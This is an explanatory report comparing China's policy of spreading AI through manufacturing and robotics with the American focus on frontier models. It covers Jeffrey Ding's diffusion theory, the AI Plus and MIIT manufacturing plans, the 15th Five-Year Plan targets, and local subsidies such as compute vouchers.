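# China's strategy of spreading AI through manufacturing and robotics, compared with the American focus on frontier models

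## What does it mean to compete by spreading AI rather than by building the strongest models?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), but in recent years they have focused on different parts of it. American companies have spent most heavily on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and on the data centres these models need. The Chinese government has used money, national plans and local officials to put AI into factories, robots and services. In an April 2026 working paper, Hao Chen, a research fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, and Meg Rithmire, a professor at Harvard Business School, called China's approach a "diffusion-forward" strategy. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms and sectors, as distinct from its invention.

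Training an AI model and using it are separate activities with separate costs. A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and many weeks, and few companies can afford it. Anyone with access to the trained model can then give it a new input, such as a photograph of a weld, and get an answer for a tiny fraction of the training cost. A factory that wants to inspect its welds this way still has to install cameras, collect pictures of its own faulty parts, connect the software to the production line and teach its staff when to overrule it. Every firm that adopts AI has to do some version of this work, and a better model removes only part of it. Firms can also use models trained in other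 countries. Many developers, especially Chinese ones, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, described two views of the contest in an interview, the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026). Many people in American national security circles picture an "innovation sprint" toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks. They expect the sprint to end within a few years and give the winner a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. Ding instead proposes a "diffusion marathon," in which the two countries spread AI through their economies over decades, with no finish line. The two sides disagree about whether having the best model brings those other advantages.

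### Ding's theory of diffusion

Ding made the case for the marathon in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The book starts from the idea of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, which people can use in most sectors of an economy and keep improving for a long time. Such a technology brings gains mainly in combination with other inventions, so the gains come late. Ding told the South China Morning Post that electrification raised American productivity only about four decades after the first dynamo, because engineers first had to develop complementary machines such as steam turbines.

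In older theories of how great powers rise, a country gets ahead by dominating one or two new, fast-growing industries, called "leading sectors", and collecting near-monopoly profits. Ding tests this idea against the industrial revolutions, and two of his cases are most relevant to China.

In the late nineteenth century, German scientists made the famous discoveries in chemistry and German firms dominated the chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead as an economy. ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* (2023) recounts that American universities trained more chemical engineers, who applied European breakthroughs in one industry after another. A century later, Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy. American universities had trained many more hardware and software engineers, and employers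 could recruit talent from abroad. The American productivity boom of the 1990s followed, and Japan did not overtake the United States, although leading-sector theory had suggested it would.

These cases share a mechanism that Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, courses and technical associations that widen the pool of people able to apply a particular technology. After a few laboratories produce an invention, each industry has to adapt it, which takes engineers who understand both the technology and the trade. Once training becomes standard, ordinary companies can hire these engineers, and the technology spreads beyond the firms that pioneered it. The institutions have changed from one industrial revolution to the next. British mechanics' institutes held night lectures during the first, and American universities set up computer science degrees during the third.

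A government that believes in leading sectors will fund elite research, pick champions and try to keep its secrets from leaking, while one that agrees with Ding will worry more about community colleges and small manufacturers.

### Measuring the gain

Ding's measure of success is productivity, and economists usually track it through total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the growth of capital and labour does not explain. The standard starting point is a production function:

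Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour and A is TFP. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital, which economists commonly set equal to the share of national income that goes to owners of capital. TFP growth therefore equals output growth, minus α times capital growth, minus (1−α) times labour growth.

If output grows by 6% in a year, capital by 8% and labour not at all, with α at 0.4, capital accounts for 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points of the growth and TFP for the remaining 2.8. If factories instead buy so many robots that capital grows by 15% while output still grows by 6%, capital accounts for all 6 points and TFP growth is zero. Because robots count as capital, a country can fill its plants with them and produce more without any gain in TFP. TFP is also a residual rather than something observed directly, so it includes measurement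 errors and the effects of idle capacity along with real improvements.

Adopting technology can raise total factor productivity (TFP) as surely as inventing it can. In testimony to the US Senate, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) cited an estimate that 93% of TFP increases in the rich OECD countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. China invented little of the technology it used between 1978 and 2007, but TFP accounted for 78% of its growth in that period. The international relations scholar David Kang cited this figure from Ding's book in a journal roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

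### Objections to the theory

Kang used that figure against Ding. He argued that a country that grew mostly through efficiency may catch up with the United States, and that Japan never could because its population was too small. Japan would have needed much higher output per head than the United States to match its total output. China has about four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per head. If Japan was bound to fall short, its failure is not evidence about the role of computers.

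Ding replied that his subject is productivity, and that Japan had come close. In the first half of the 1990s, Japanese output per head peaked at around 85% of the American level and total output at 71%. China's economy in 2025 was about 65% the size of America's, with a wider gap in total factor productivity. These numbers support counting Japan as a serious challenger, but they do not show that weak diffusion stopped it, since Japan also put off economic reform for decades, as Kang pointed out.

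Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, doubted that anyone can recognise a general-purpose technology before it has had its effects, which would make the theory useful for little beyond explaining the past. Ding pointed to research that scores technologies by how many different classes of patent mention them. Drezner's objection has limited force for AI, because the Chinese and American governments already treat it as general-purpose. His complaint that the book leaves out politics is harder to dismiss. Ding conceded that a diffusion policy spreads its benefits thinly over many people, while a policy favouring one industry creates winners who will lobby for it.

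Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen briefly raised what may be the most important question, which is whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate, so that its own self-replication drives its diffusion. Ding's mechanism depends on people who can fit a technology to a particular use, and they are scarce. If strong models come to do much of that fitting themselves, a country with better models could also spread them faster, and the contest to build the strongest models would start to merge with the contest to spread AI. The historical cases cannot settle this, because technologies like electricity could not do that work themselves.

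### The diffusion deficit of 2023

Ding applied the theory to China and told the Senate's intelligence committee in September 2023 that the country had a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it was strong at innovating but weak at spreading innovations, as the Soviet Union had been in the 1970s.

Ding's main evidence came from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, published by the UN's intellectual property agency. He sorted its indicators into two groups, innovation and diffusion. The innovation group included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, while the diffusion group included links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group, so a lower average is better.

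| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

China and the United States were nearly level on innovation, but China trailed by twenty places on diffusion. It also trailed on other measures. In 2018, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over double the Chinese rate. In 2020 and 2021, 29 Chinese universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American universities. Ding granted that China had spread some technologies very quickly, including mobile payments and high-speed rail, but he considered these exceptions.

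All of these statistics date from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT, and Ding testified six months before the Chinese government announced its present programme. The figures therefore describe the programme's starting point. They also measure diffusion only indirectly. A ranking of ties between universities and business helps indicate whether AI is likely to spread, but it doesn't measure how many factories use it. Ding sorted the indicators himself, and another analyst might have divided them differently.

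In the 2025 CSIS podcast *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Ding still judged the United States better placed to spread AI because more of its institutions train AI engineers to an adequate standard, and he faulted China for neglecting broad technical education. He limits the claim to economic growth. He told the senators that for military power or control of supply chains, it may be right to look first at who innovates.

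### From Made in China 2025 to AI Plus

Four government bodies handle most of China's AI policy. The State Council, the cabinet led by the premier, issues the national plans that ministries and provinces must carry out. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and software, and writes the detailed targets for each industry. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, drafts the five-year plans and approves major investment projects. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and data, and registers generative AI services before they open to the public.

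The present programme dates back to May 2015, when the State Council published Made in China 2025. That plan named ten priority industries, including robotics, and aimed to replace foreign components with Chinese ones. Two months later the State Council issued Internet Plus, a plan to connect existing businesses to the internet. AI was only the eleventh item in that document, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The typical Internet Plus company was a middleman such as Didi, which matched passengers with taxis without changing the taxis themselves.

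In July 2017 the State Council issued a plan for AI itself, which aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. That goal is still "a fixture of practically every Congressional briefing", according to *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026). Premier Li Qiang introduced AI Plus in his annual work report to the legislature in March 2024. In August 2025 the State Council set out the full programme for putting AI into every sector.

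Ding's distinction shows how these plans differ. Made in China 2025 is close to a pure leading-sector policy, a list of industries to win. The 2017 plan combined applications with an ambition to lead in invention, and comes closest to the race American officials imagine. Internet Plus and AI Plus aim to spread a technology through every industry, which Ding had said China was failing to do.

### Chen and Rithmire's thesis

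Chen and Rithmire argue that the two countries now have different ideas of what AI is for. *The AI Race Goes Global*, the HBS AI Institute's summary of their argument, traces the American approach to a service economy, private capital and a fixation on AGI, and says it uses AI mainly to amplify cognitive work. China is betting that AI will matter most in manufacturing, logistics and the rapid commercialisation of physical goods, where the country already has scale. In Chinese policy, Chen and Rithmire write, "AI was not imagined as an end in itself." Better models still help, but China's strategy puts more weight on lowering costs and developing uses specific to each sector.

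Chen and Rithmire also stress the institutions that make this strategy possible. They call China an "investor-state", one that steers industry by owning shares in firms as well as by regulating and subsidising them. Local governments turn central goals into their own mandates. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen also pointed to large manufacturers willing to use robots and AI agents in their factories and a home market large enough to sustain their sales. He said that none of this "emerge[s] naturally from frontier model leadership."

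Chen calls diffusion the "end game" but does not see it as opposed to AGI, and he allows that breakthroughs in frontier models may be the most important upstream variable. His example is Tesla, which had what he considers arguably the best autonomous driving system in the world but still needed years of factory work and supplier development to mass-produce competitive cars.

Others who follow Chinese policy broadly agree about its aims. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not seeking AGI but want a full range of capabilities, from chips to applications. In a panel transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese academic Gong Ke noted that the AI Plus document never mentions AGI. He was wrong to add that it never mentions chips, since the translation in Geopolitechs includes support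 for breakthroughs in AI chips and for stronger foundation models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the direction of Chinese developers to constraints on their industry as well as to Beijing's priorities.

Ding and the two Harvard researchers share a premise but disagree about what makes a technology spread. Ding emphasises a wide base of trained people, and suspects that decentralised systems are better at producing one. Chen and Rithmire emphasise state capital, local officials and dense networks of suppliers, where China is strong. The Japanese case doesn't fit neatly with either explanation. Japan had superb manufacturers and close ties between government and industry, but on Ding's account, as the historian Victor Seow summarises it in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, its challenge faded because computers did not transform its services deeply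 enough.

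## What has Beijing told industry to do with AI?

Most of the central government's instructions to industry on AI are in three documents. The State Council published the AI Plus Opinions, which cover the whole of society, in August 2025. In Chinese government usage, "opinions" are directives to lower levels of the state. Ministries and provinces have to act on them but have a good deal of freedom in how they do it. In January 2026, MIIT and seven other agencies published a more detailed plan for manufacturing. Two months later, the national legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's national development plan for 2026 to 2030.

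### The AI Plus Opinions

The State Council (2025) addressed its Opinions to every province and ministry and named six fields for AI: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Outside industry, it called for schools to try virtual teachers, clinics to use AI to help with diagnoses, and officials to use it to give early warning of disasters.

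The State Council wants manufacturers to use AI at every stage, from design and pilot testing to production and service. It also wants better industrial software, the programs engineers use to design parts and run production lines. It includes farming under industry too, with AI for crop breeding and agricultural robots, along with services such as logistics, finance and law.

The best-known targets in the Opinions are for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and intelligent agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. For 2035 the State Council gave no figure, only the goal that China will have fully entered an "intelligent economy". Smart terminals are devices with AI built in, and the State Council's examples include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks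 with little supervision, such as checking stock and reordering a part.

The State Council also promised support, including data, computing power, training and government money. It asked officials to tolerate failed trials, which matters because a failed project can damage a career in China. It wanted AI used for dangerous work and for jobs that employers struggle to fill.

### The manufacturing plan

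The Opinions contain no target for factories. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) filled that gap. The agencies that signed it with MIIT include the NDRC, the CAC and the body that supervises the largest state-owned enterprises. They completed the text in December 2025, and nearly all of its targets for 2027 are things an official can count:

| Target for 2027 | Number |
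|---|---|
| General-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing | 3 to 5 |
| High-level industrial agents | 1,000 |
| High-quality industrial datasets | 100 |
| Typical application scenarios in wide use | 500 |
| Benchmark firms | 1,000 |
| Globally influential firms that dominate an AI ecosystem | 2 to 3 |

An application scenario is a particular job for AI, such as spotting cracks in a casting. Benchmark firms are those that others should copy.

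The targets for models, datasets and agents depend on one another. A general-purpose model has little information about any particular factory, so developers adapt it with an industry's own data to make an industry model. MIIT wants one for every sector. Small models then handle narrow jobs on the shop floor that need fast, reliable answers. Data is often the hardest part to get, because firms keep their production records to themselves or never collected them. To address this, MIIT has a scheme called "Model-Data Resonance", under which officials list the data that industry models need and push firms to appoint chief data officers.

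MIIT also wants more companies that "understand AI and know industry" to tune models and sell them to manufacturers, and it wants courses that train people in both subjects. This is close to Ding's skill infrastructure. However, the 2027 targets include numbers for agents and datasets but not for trained engineers.

MIIT expects leading companies and central state-owned enterprises to open their operations for AI trials first, and smaller firms to copy what works. Help for smaller firms includes compute vouchers, which are local subsidies that pay part of a firm's bill for AI computing.

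Some of the plan concerns suppliers of AI more than its users. It calls for China to have a secure supply of core AI technologies by 2027, and MIIT supports work on high-end training chips. The ministry wants agents inside machine tools and industrial robots, the programmable multi-axis machines that already weld and lift in factories. It also wants training grounds and model production lines for humanoid robots, which have a roughly human upper body, on legs or wheels, and are meant for tasks designed around people. The plan also aims for two or three globally influential firms, which in Ding's terms is a leading-sector policy inside a diffusion plan.

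### What a steelworks should do

In the first appendix, MIIT sets out how AI should change each of the main branches of manufacturing, starting with steel and including cement, ships, medicines and software.

A steelworks turns ore or scrap into molten metal, refines it, casts it into slabs and rolls the slabs into plate or coil. Hours can pass between stages, and a casting fault may appear only after rolling. Much of the skill lies with operators who have learned how a furnace behaves.

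MIIT first wants public datasets and knowledge bases that firms across the industry can use, and platforms that turn AI research into working systems. It then wants "dynamic" models, which follow a process as it changes over time, for every stage of production. On top of these, developers should build large models and agents for vision, prediction and decision-making, drawing on both the known physics and chemistry of steelmaking and practical experience. That combination makes sense because serious faults are rare, so a model trained only on past records would have few examples to learn from.

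Some of the functions on MIIT's list would give people better information. A system would monitor the condition of critical equipment in real time and forecast product properties, such as the strength of a plate before anyone cuts a sample for the laboratory. It would also trace defects to their source, so that engineers could link a crack in a rolled plate to the conditions under which the slab was cast.

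In its other functions, the system would make decisions, adjusting process settings as conditions change, scheduling work across the whole plant and making corrections in real time. Furnace operators and production planners now do much of this work. A wrong setting can spoil a batch or damage equipment, but the steel entry contains no rule on when a person must approve a change or may override it.

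MIIT expects higher production efficiency, better products, less waste of resources, and improved safety and service, but it gives no figures or baselines for these gains. Some entries for other industries include technical figures, such as monitoring yarn tension to the micron in textiles and making adjustments within milliseconds in electronics. These figures describe how precisely a system should work rather than how much a factory would gain from it.

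The 15th Five-Year Plan lists steel among the industries that need "structural adjustment", and the government wants inefficient capacity across industry to close. Using AI to cut the ore, energy and labour needed per tonne of steel would fit that aim, but using it only to roll more steel would add to supply in an economy where, as the Plan acknowledges, demand is already weak.

### What a single firm should do

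The second appendix is a guide for individual manufacturers, written much like an engineering checklist. A firm first measures itself against national standards for data management and digital maturity to find its bottlenecks. It then chooses where to use AI, weighing the costs and risks.

MIIT recommends starting with business management and with research and design, then bringing in pilot testing and production in phases. This order is surprising because Chen and Rithmire contrast China's strategy with the American use of AI for cognitive work, yet a Chinese manufacturer that follows the guide will begin with much the same office and design tasks as an American one. Starting there is practical, since a mistake in an instruction to a furnace can cost far more than one in a draft report.

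A model needs information from the machines before it can be used on the production line. MIIT tells firms to upgrade "dumb" equipment by fitting sensors and smart meters, and to improve their networks and control software. It also suggests a knowledge base with separate libraries for the principles behind each process, for simulations, and for experience such as past failures and good practice. For a small supplier with old machines, most of the work and probably most of the cost will come before it uses any AI.

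MIIT advises most firms to rent cloud services first, and reserves private computing centres for firms with good digital foundations and sensitive data. It recommends training models in the cloud and running small ones on equipment near the production line, where delays matter. Many Chinese organisations would have to change their habits to follow this advice. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China cited a state-backed think tank's estimate that cloud utilisation is about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. She blamed the gap on state-owned enterprises and government agencies, which for years preferred to run their own servers.

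The guide is also specific about how to adapt a model, and tells firms to try the cheaper methods first:

1. Write better instructions for the model, and keep a library of those that work.
2. Connect the model to company documents and databases, so that it can look up current information before answering.
3. Retrain a small part of the model's parameters on the firm's own data.
4. Retrain all of the parameters, which needs the most data and computing power.

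MIIT's advice on training methods also depends on the job. For quality inspection, it suggests taking a model already trained on many images and retraining it on a small number of labelled defects. For production scheduling, it recommends full retraining on the line's historical data. It advises training models that diagnose faulty machines on sound recordings as well as sensor readings.

MIIT wants firms to choose measures of success before they choose a model. In production these include the pass rate, the rate of missed warnings and the rate of false alarms. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 plates a mill inspects are cracked. A model that misses 5% of the cracked plates and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones will let 5 cracked plates through and stop 198 good ones. Only about a third of the 293 plates it flags will be cracked. A more sensitive model would catch more cracks but also stop more good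 plates, and the right balance depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. MIIT asks firms to track both error rates but sets no acceptable level for either.

The firm then tests the model in real production, connects it to existing systems, and regularly reviews its accuracy, speed, cost, security and stability. MIIT mostly uses words such as "encourage" and "prioritise" here, so the guide is more advice than regulation.

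### Industry and robots in the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan gives these goals higher political priority. Writing for DigiChina, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has a box on AI Plus with the same six fields as the 2025 Opinions. The industrial part repeats the aim of using AI from design through to operations and adds some energy uses, such as controlling the power grid and forecasting wind and solar output. The planners give one phrase to exploring paths towards general AI.

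The planners put robots on two lists. Robotics is among the "strategic emerging industries", alongside new-energy vehicles and aerospace. These industries already sell products, and the government wants to speed their growth by opening up more places to use them. Embodied AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, is among the "industries of the future", with quantum technology, nuclear fusion and 6G. The government promises these industries research institutes, more funding and ways of sharing risk, so the planners are treating embodied AI as a longer-term bet. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, saw the second listing as a promotion for embodied AI.

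For embodied AI, the planners want shared environments where robots can train in simulation and in the physical world, and models that combine a "large brain" and a "small brain". In Chinese robotics, the large brain interprets the surroundings and makes plans, and the small brain controls balance and movement. The other tasks are to improve components and commercialise humanoid robots faster. Elsewhere in the Plan, the government says it will deploy embodied AI where labour is short or conditions are dangerous. Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, later named mining, work at height and emergency response as priorities for AI projects, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026).

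The Plan has few figures for any of this. It calls for manufacturing to keep an "appropriate" share of the economy and for total factor productivity to "rise steadily". Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the Plan had many aspirations but few specifics.

### What would 70% mean?

It is hard to tell what the AI Plus percentages measure, although they look more precise than these phrases. The State Council did not define the numerator or denominator of its penetration rate, which could be the share of people who use AI, of devices that contain it or of firms that have adopted it. The rate also combines terminals such as phones, which people buy, with agents, which companies install, and it does not separate trials from daily use.

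Commentators have interpreted the term differently. Geopolitechs' *China Releases AI Plus Policy* translated it as a "usage rate" and predicted that AI would become a daily necessity for over 70% of people. Digital Watch's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption* described it as a target for 70% of the population, or nearly a billion people, to use AI. Neither interpretation has much to do with MIIT's factories.

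If the figure refers to devices, whether China meets the target still depends on whether officials count sales or devices in use. 朱 and 张 (2026) reported for China's state broadcaster, in *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%*, that Wang expected AI phones and computers to outsell other models for the first time in 2026. Suppose people replace their devices every four years, total sales stay constant, and AI models make up 10% of sales in 2024, 30% in 2025, 55% in 2026 and 75% in 2027. China would then meet the 2027 target if officials count sales. If they count devices in use, the share would be the average of the four years, 42.5%, and China would miss the target by a wide margin.

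In spring 2026, months after the State Council set the target, MIIT and other agencies introduced a national standard, GB/Z 177-2026, that defines AI terminals, grades them and sets out how to test them, the trade newspaper 中国电子报 reported. The standard is non-binding guidance and doesn't cover agents. It would let officials decide whether a phone counts as an AI phone, but they would still have to choose a denominator for the target.

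Officials already report a higher percentage on a different measure. In July 2026 Wang put the overall penetration of AI in "key industries" above 80%, and Xinhua repeated the figure in December. Neither report explains which industries are included or how much a firm must use AI to be counted. Xinhua's December article also described many applications before 2026 as sample projects. Both statements can be true if a single pilot project is enough for a company to count as a user.

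### Signals or obligations?

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, argued in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that the percentages are aspirations. She thinks the central government uses them to show party officials and firms where to put their effort, and that the working detail is in plans for particular sectors and provinces. Events since then fit her account. Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) reported that MIIT had issued a separate plan for software, with a first stage ending in 2028. The city of Chongqing has written its own five-year plan for AI.

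The case for taking the numbers more seriously depends on how officials respond to them. *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre in Australia, also noted that nobody had explained how to measure penetration. But it argued that the short deadline pushes institutions to start AI projects now, and that China has a decent record of carrying out ten-year plans. Its example was Made in China 2025, which did well in electric vehicles and rail equipment and less well in aircraft and chips. That record is better evidence that Beijing can build up chosen industries than that it can get a technology into every industry.

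The Five-Year Plan labels each of its 20 main indicators "binding" or "anticipatory". Governments must deliver the binding ones, while planners expect the anticipatory ones to come mainly from the market. The eight binding indicators cover schooling, pollution and climate, forests, grain and energy. The indicator closest to AI is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which should rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030, and it is anticipatory. None of the 20 measures the use of AI. By its own classification, the government is more firmly committed to forest coverage than to 90% penetration.

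Non-binding targets can still drive investment. According to Schaefer, local governments raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without checking whether the local grid could supply them or whether anyone needed the capacity. The new Plan tries to bring that construction under central control. Companies also respond to government signals. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management told DigiChina that the model developer Zhipu AI had adapted its models to Chinese chips before the Plan was final, because large public-sector contracts had come to depend on doing so.

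MIIT's counts for 2027 are easier to check than the percentages, but they are also easier to meet nominally. The ministry will select the 1,000 benchmark firms, and it can decide what makes an agent "high-level" or a scenario "typical". In November 2026 the NDRC was still promising guidance on how to classify application scenarios, according to the business news outlet 第一财经's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026). A province could report dozens of scenarios and agents without its factories producing anything more cheaply. Arcesati suggested that rising output per worker in each industry would be more informative than the number of robots installed.

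## How do the central plans reach a factory?

The State Council set national targets as percentages and MIIT set targets for manufacturing as counts, but factories mostly deal with local governments. Provinces, cities and urban districts write their own plans, hand out subsidies and decide which companies qualify. Jiangsu, the coastal province north of Shanghai, and Changzhou, an industrial city within it, illustrate the steps.

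### From Beijing to Changzhou

Jiangsu published its plan in June 2026, five months after MIIT's. The Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for “Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing”* (2026) sets targets of about 100 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and at least 100 benchmark users of AI by 2027. The province also promises an "AI + Manufacturing" diagnosis, in effect a check on how a company could use AI, for every industrial firm above designated size. These firms have annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan and are the ones most Chinese industrial statistics cover.

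Jiangsu sets targets in the same categories as MIIT, but sizes them for one province. The exception is datasets, where Jiangsu's target equals MIIT's target for the whole country.

Changzhou issued a three-year plan in the same month. By 2028 the city wants 150 typical scenarios for AI in manufacturing, 500 new smart factories rated "advanced" or higher, and a core AI industry worth over 40 billion yuan. One of its districts, the Changzhou Economic Development Zone, now sets aside 20 million yuan a year for vouchers that firms can put toward their AI bills. These figures come from the *China Securities Journal*'s *智变常州* (2026), a favourable article illustrated with photographs from the city's propaganda department.

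The last step is a project in a single firm. In 2018 Weiyi, a Changzhou company that makes AI inspection systems, found its first customer in a local manufacturer of precision parts, where several thousand workers checked pieces for dents and scratches by eye. Weiyi combined cameras, image-recognition software and robot arms to take over the job. Its chairman, Zhang Zhiqi, told a newspaper that the market for inspection alone is small because customers usually want the fault repaired as well, so the company added grinding, welding and assembly. MIIT has since listed Weiyi among its typical cases of AI use, but the business predates all the present plans. Officials can therefore count such a firm towards their targets even if their plans did not lead it to adopt AI.

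The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai unveils 'AI + Manufacturing' plan* (2025) sets a target of 100 demonstration scenarios by 2027. Dongguan, a manufacturing city in the south, aims for 300 by 2028, according to the Dongguan Municipal Government's *东莞市加快建设“人工智能+”城市实施方案* (2026). With Changzhou's 150, the three cities' targets total 550, while MIIT's target for all of China is 500 by 2027. The comparison is rough, because two of the cities' deadlines are later and Dongguan's total also covers public services, but the national target still looks undemanding.

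### What officials gain

Provincial and city officials win promotion by producing visible achievements in priority sectors while in post, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. An official can show a superior a demonstration factory as soon as it opens, but small savings at hundreds of suppliers are harder to show and may appear only after the official has moved on.

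Cities also compete for national titles and money. Provinces usually have to commit their own funds to get capital from the national AI fund, which gives local officials another reason to show results. In 2026 MIIT and the National Data Administration began choosing cities for "Model-Data Resonance", a scheme for building industrial datasets and models together. Huanqiu's *推动“人工智能+制造”走深走实* (2026) reported that the scheme covers 20 manufacturing industries and that officials will judge progress by indicators and staged assessments.

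This competition pushes local targets above national ones. *Wuxi City's Three-Year Action Plan* (2025), from a city also in Jiangsu, promises that every industrial firm above designated size will complete an "intelligent transformation" by the end of 2027. It also promises a total of 5,000 smart factories.

### Who pays for the computing?

Compute vouchers help firms that rent AI chips to train or run their own models. Model vouchers pay part of the bill when a firm uses another company's model, whether it pays by use or buys a licence. Some cities also issue data vouchers for buying training data.

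The NDRC encouraged compute vouchers in December 2023, and cities have since set their own rates. In most places the vouchers cover 30% to 60% of costs, according to American Affairs. *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), from Shanghai's Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, allotted 600 million yuan to compute vouchers, 300 million to model vouchers and 100 million to data vouchers. Beijing E-Town (2026), a development zone in the capital, offers the highest rate for models.

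| Place | Voucher | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Compute | Up to 30% from the city; up to 100% for one year with district money |
| Shanghai | Model | Up to 50%, at most 5 million yuan |
| Shanghai | Data | Up to 30%, at most 5 million yuan |
| Beijing | Compute | 40% for Chinese-made computing, 30% for foreign |
| Shenzhen | Compute | 50%, or up to 60% for start-ups |
| Hangzhou | Compute | Up to 60% |
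| Beijing E-Town | Model | Up to 65% |

The rates also steer what firms buy. Beijing pays more for Chinese-made computing, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* notes that firms can use model vouchers only for models registered with the CAC, the internet regulator. The institute puts a typical compute voucher at $140,000 to $200,000 and the maximum at about $1.1 million, in Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou. These sums are enough to train a small specialised model or run an existing one, but far too little to train a frontier model.

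In Shanghai a voucher works more like an expenses claim. Under the city's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), firms apply in one of four rounds a year and submit contracts, invoices, bank receipts and an auditor's report, which district officials check first. For computing, a firm must also list each task with start and end times that match the original logs to the second. The sample form shows a firm that rented 128 chips for 90 days and used 88% of the 11,520 chip-days. These checks make it hard to claim for idle chips, but a small manufacturer has to pay first and do a good deal of paperwork. Beijing E-Town avoids this by deducting the subsidy at purchase.

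Vouchers cover only a small part of what a typical factory spends. Suppose a parts maker spends 5 million yuan on an inspection project, with 4.6 million going to cameras, sensors, networks and installation and 400,000 to model access. A 50% model voucher would return 200,000 yuan, or 4% of the total. AI developers benefit much more because computing is their main expense. The priority sectors in Shanghai's spring 2026 voucher round included finance, education, advertising and embodied AI, but not manufacturing as such.

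Shanghai aimed its support more directly at factories in July 2026, when the commission published *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (2026) to carry out MIIT's manufacturing plan. Firms can now get up to 40 million yuan for renting computing power for industrial models and agents, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts support for AI in manufacturing* (2026). At the 2025 subsidy rate of 30%, a firm would have to spend about 133 million yuan to reach that limit. The limit for one firm is twice the Changzhou zone's annual budget for all its vouchers.

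Chongqing, in the southwest, subsidises the whole project instead. Its *重庆市促进实数融合推动“人工智能+制造”若干政策* (2026) offers firms up to 10% of their investment in a "future factory", capped at 5 million yuan. The subsidy covers the sensors and machinery that vouchers leave out, but it also rewards firms for spending more.

In April 2026, MIIT announced a national campaign to set up computing "banks" and "supermarkets" for smaller firms (Cheng, 2026, *China explores 'token banks' for SMEs*). The ministry wants a cheap computing service with wide coverage by the end of 2028.

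### Testing, first customers and advisers

Many industrial AI systems work in a laboratory and then fail on a dusty production line, where the lighting, materials and machines vary. AI pilot bases are meant to prevent this by letting developers test a system under near-industrial conditions before a factory depends on it. MIIT also wants the bases to turn successful trials into solutions that other firms can copy. Jiangsu is building national bases for manufacturing in Nanjing and Suzhou. Shanghai will pay up to 20 million yuan towards a pilot-scale facility and up to 10 million for using embodied AI robots in real production.

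MIIT looks to the central state-owned enterprises, which answer directly to the national government, to go first. Formally, the ministry only "encourages" them to provide large-scale uses for AI. But the State Council or the Communist Party appoints their leaders, so a request carries more weight than it would with a private firm. *智能工厂发展报告* (2026), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, gives the example of Sinopec, the state oil company. Sinopec's Jinling plant has a safety system that combines video, staff locations and process data, then identifies dangerous behaviour and proposes a response.

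State firms also certify the advanced smart factories within their own groups, and MIIT wants their technology subsidiaries to sell AI services to industry. A state group can therefore be the supplier, customer and certifier of the same project.

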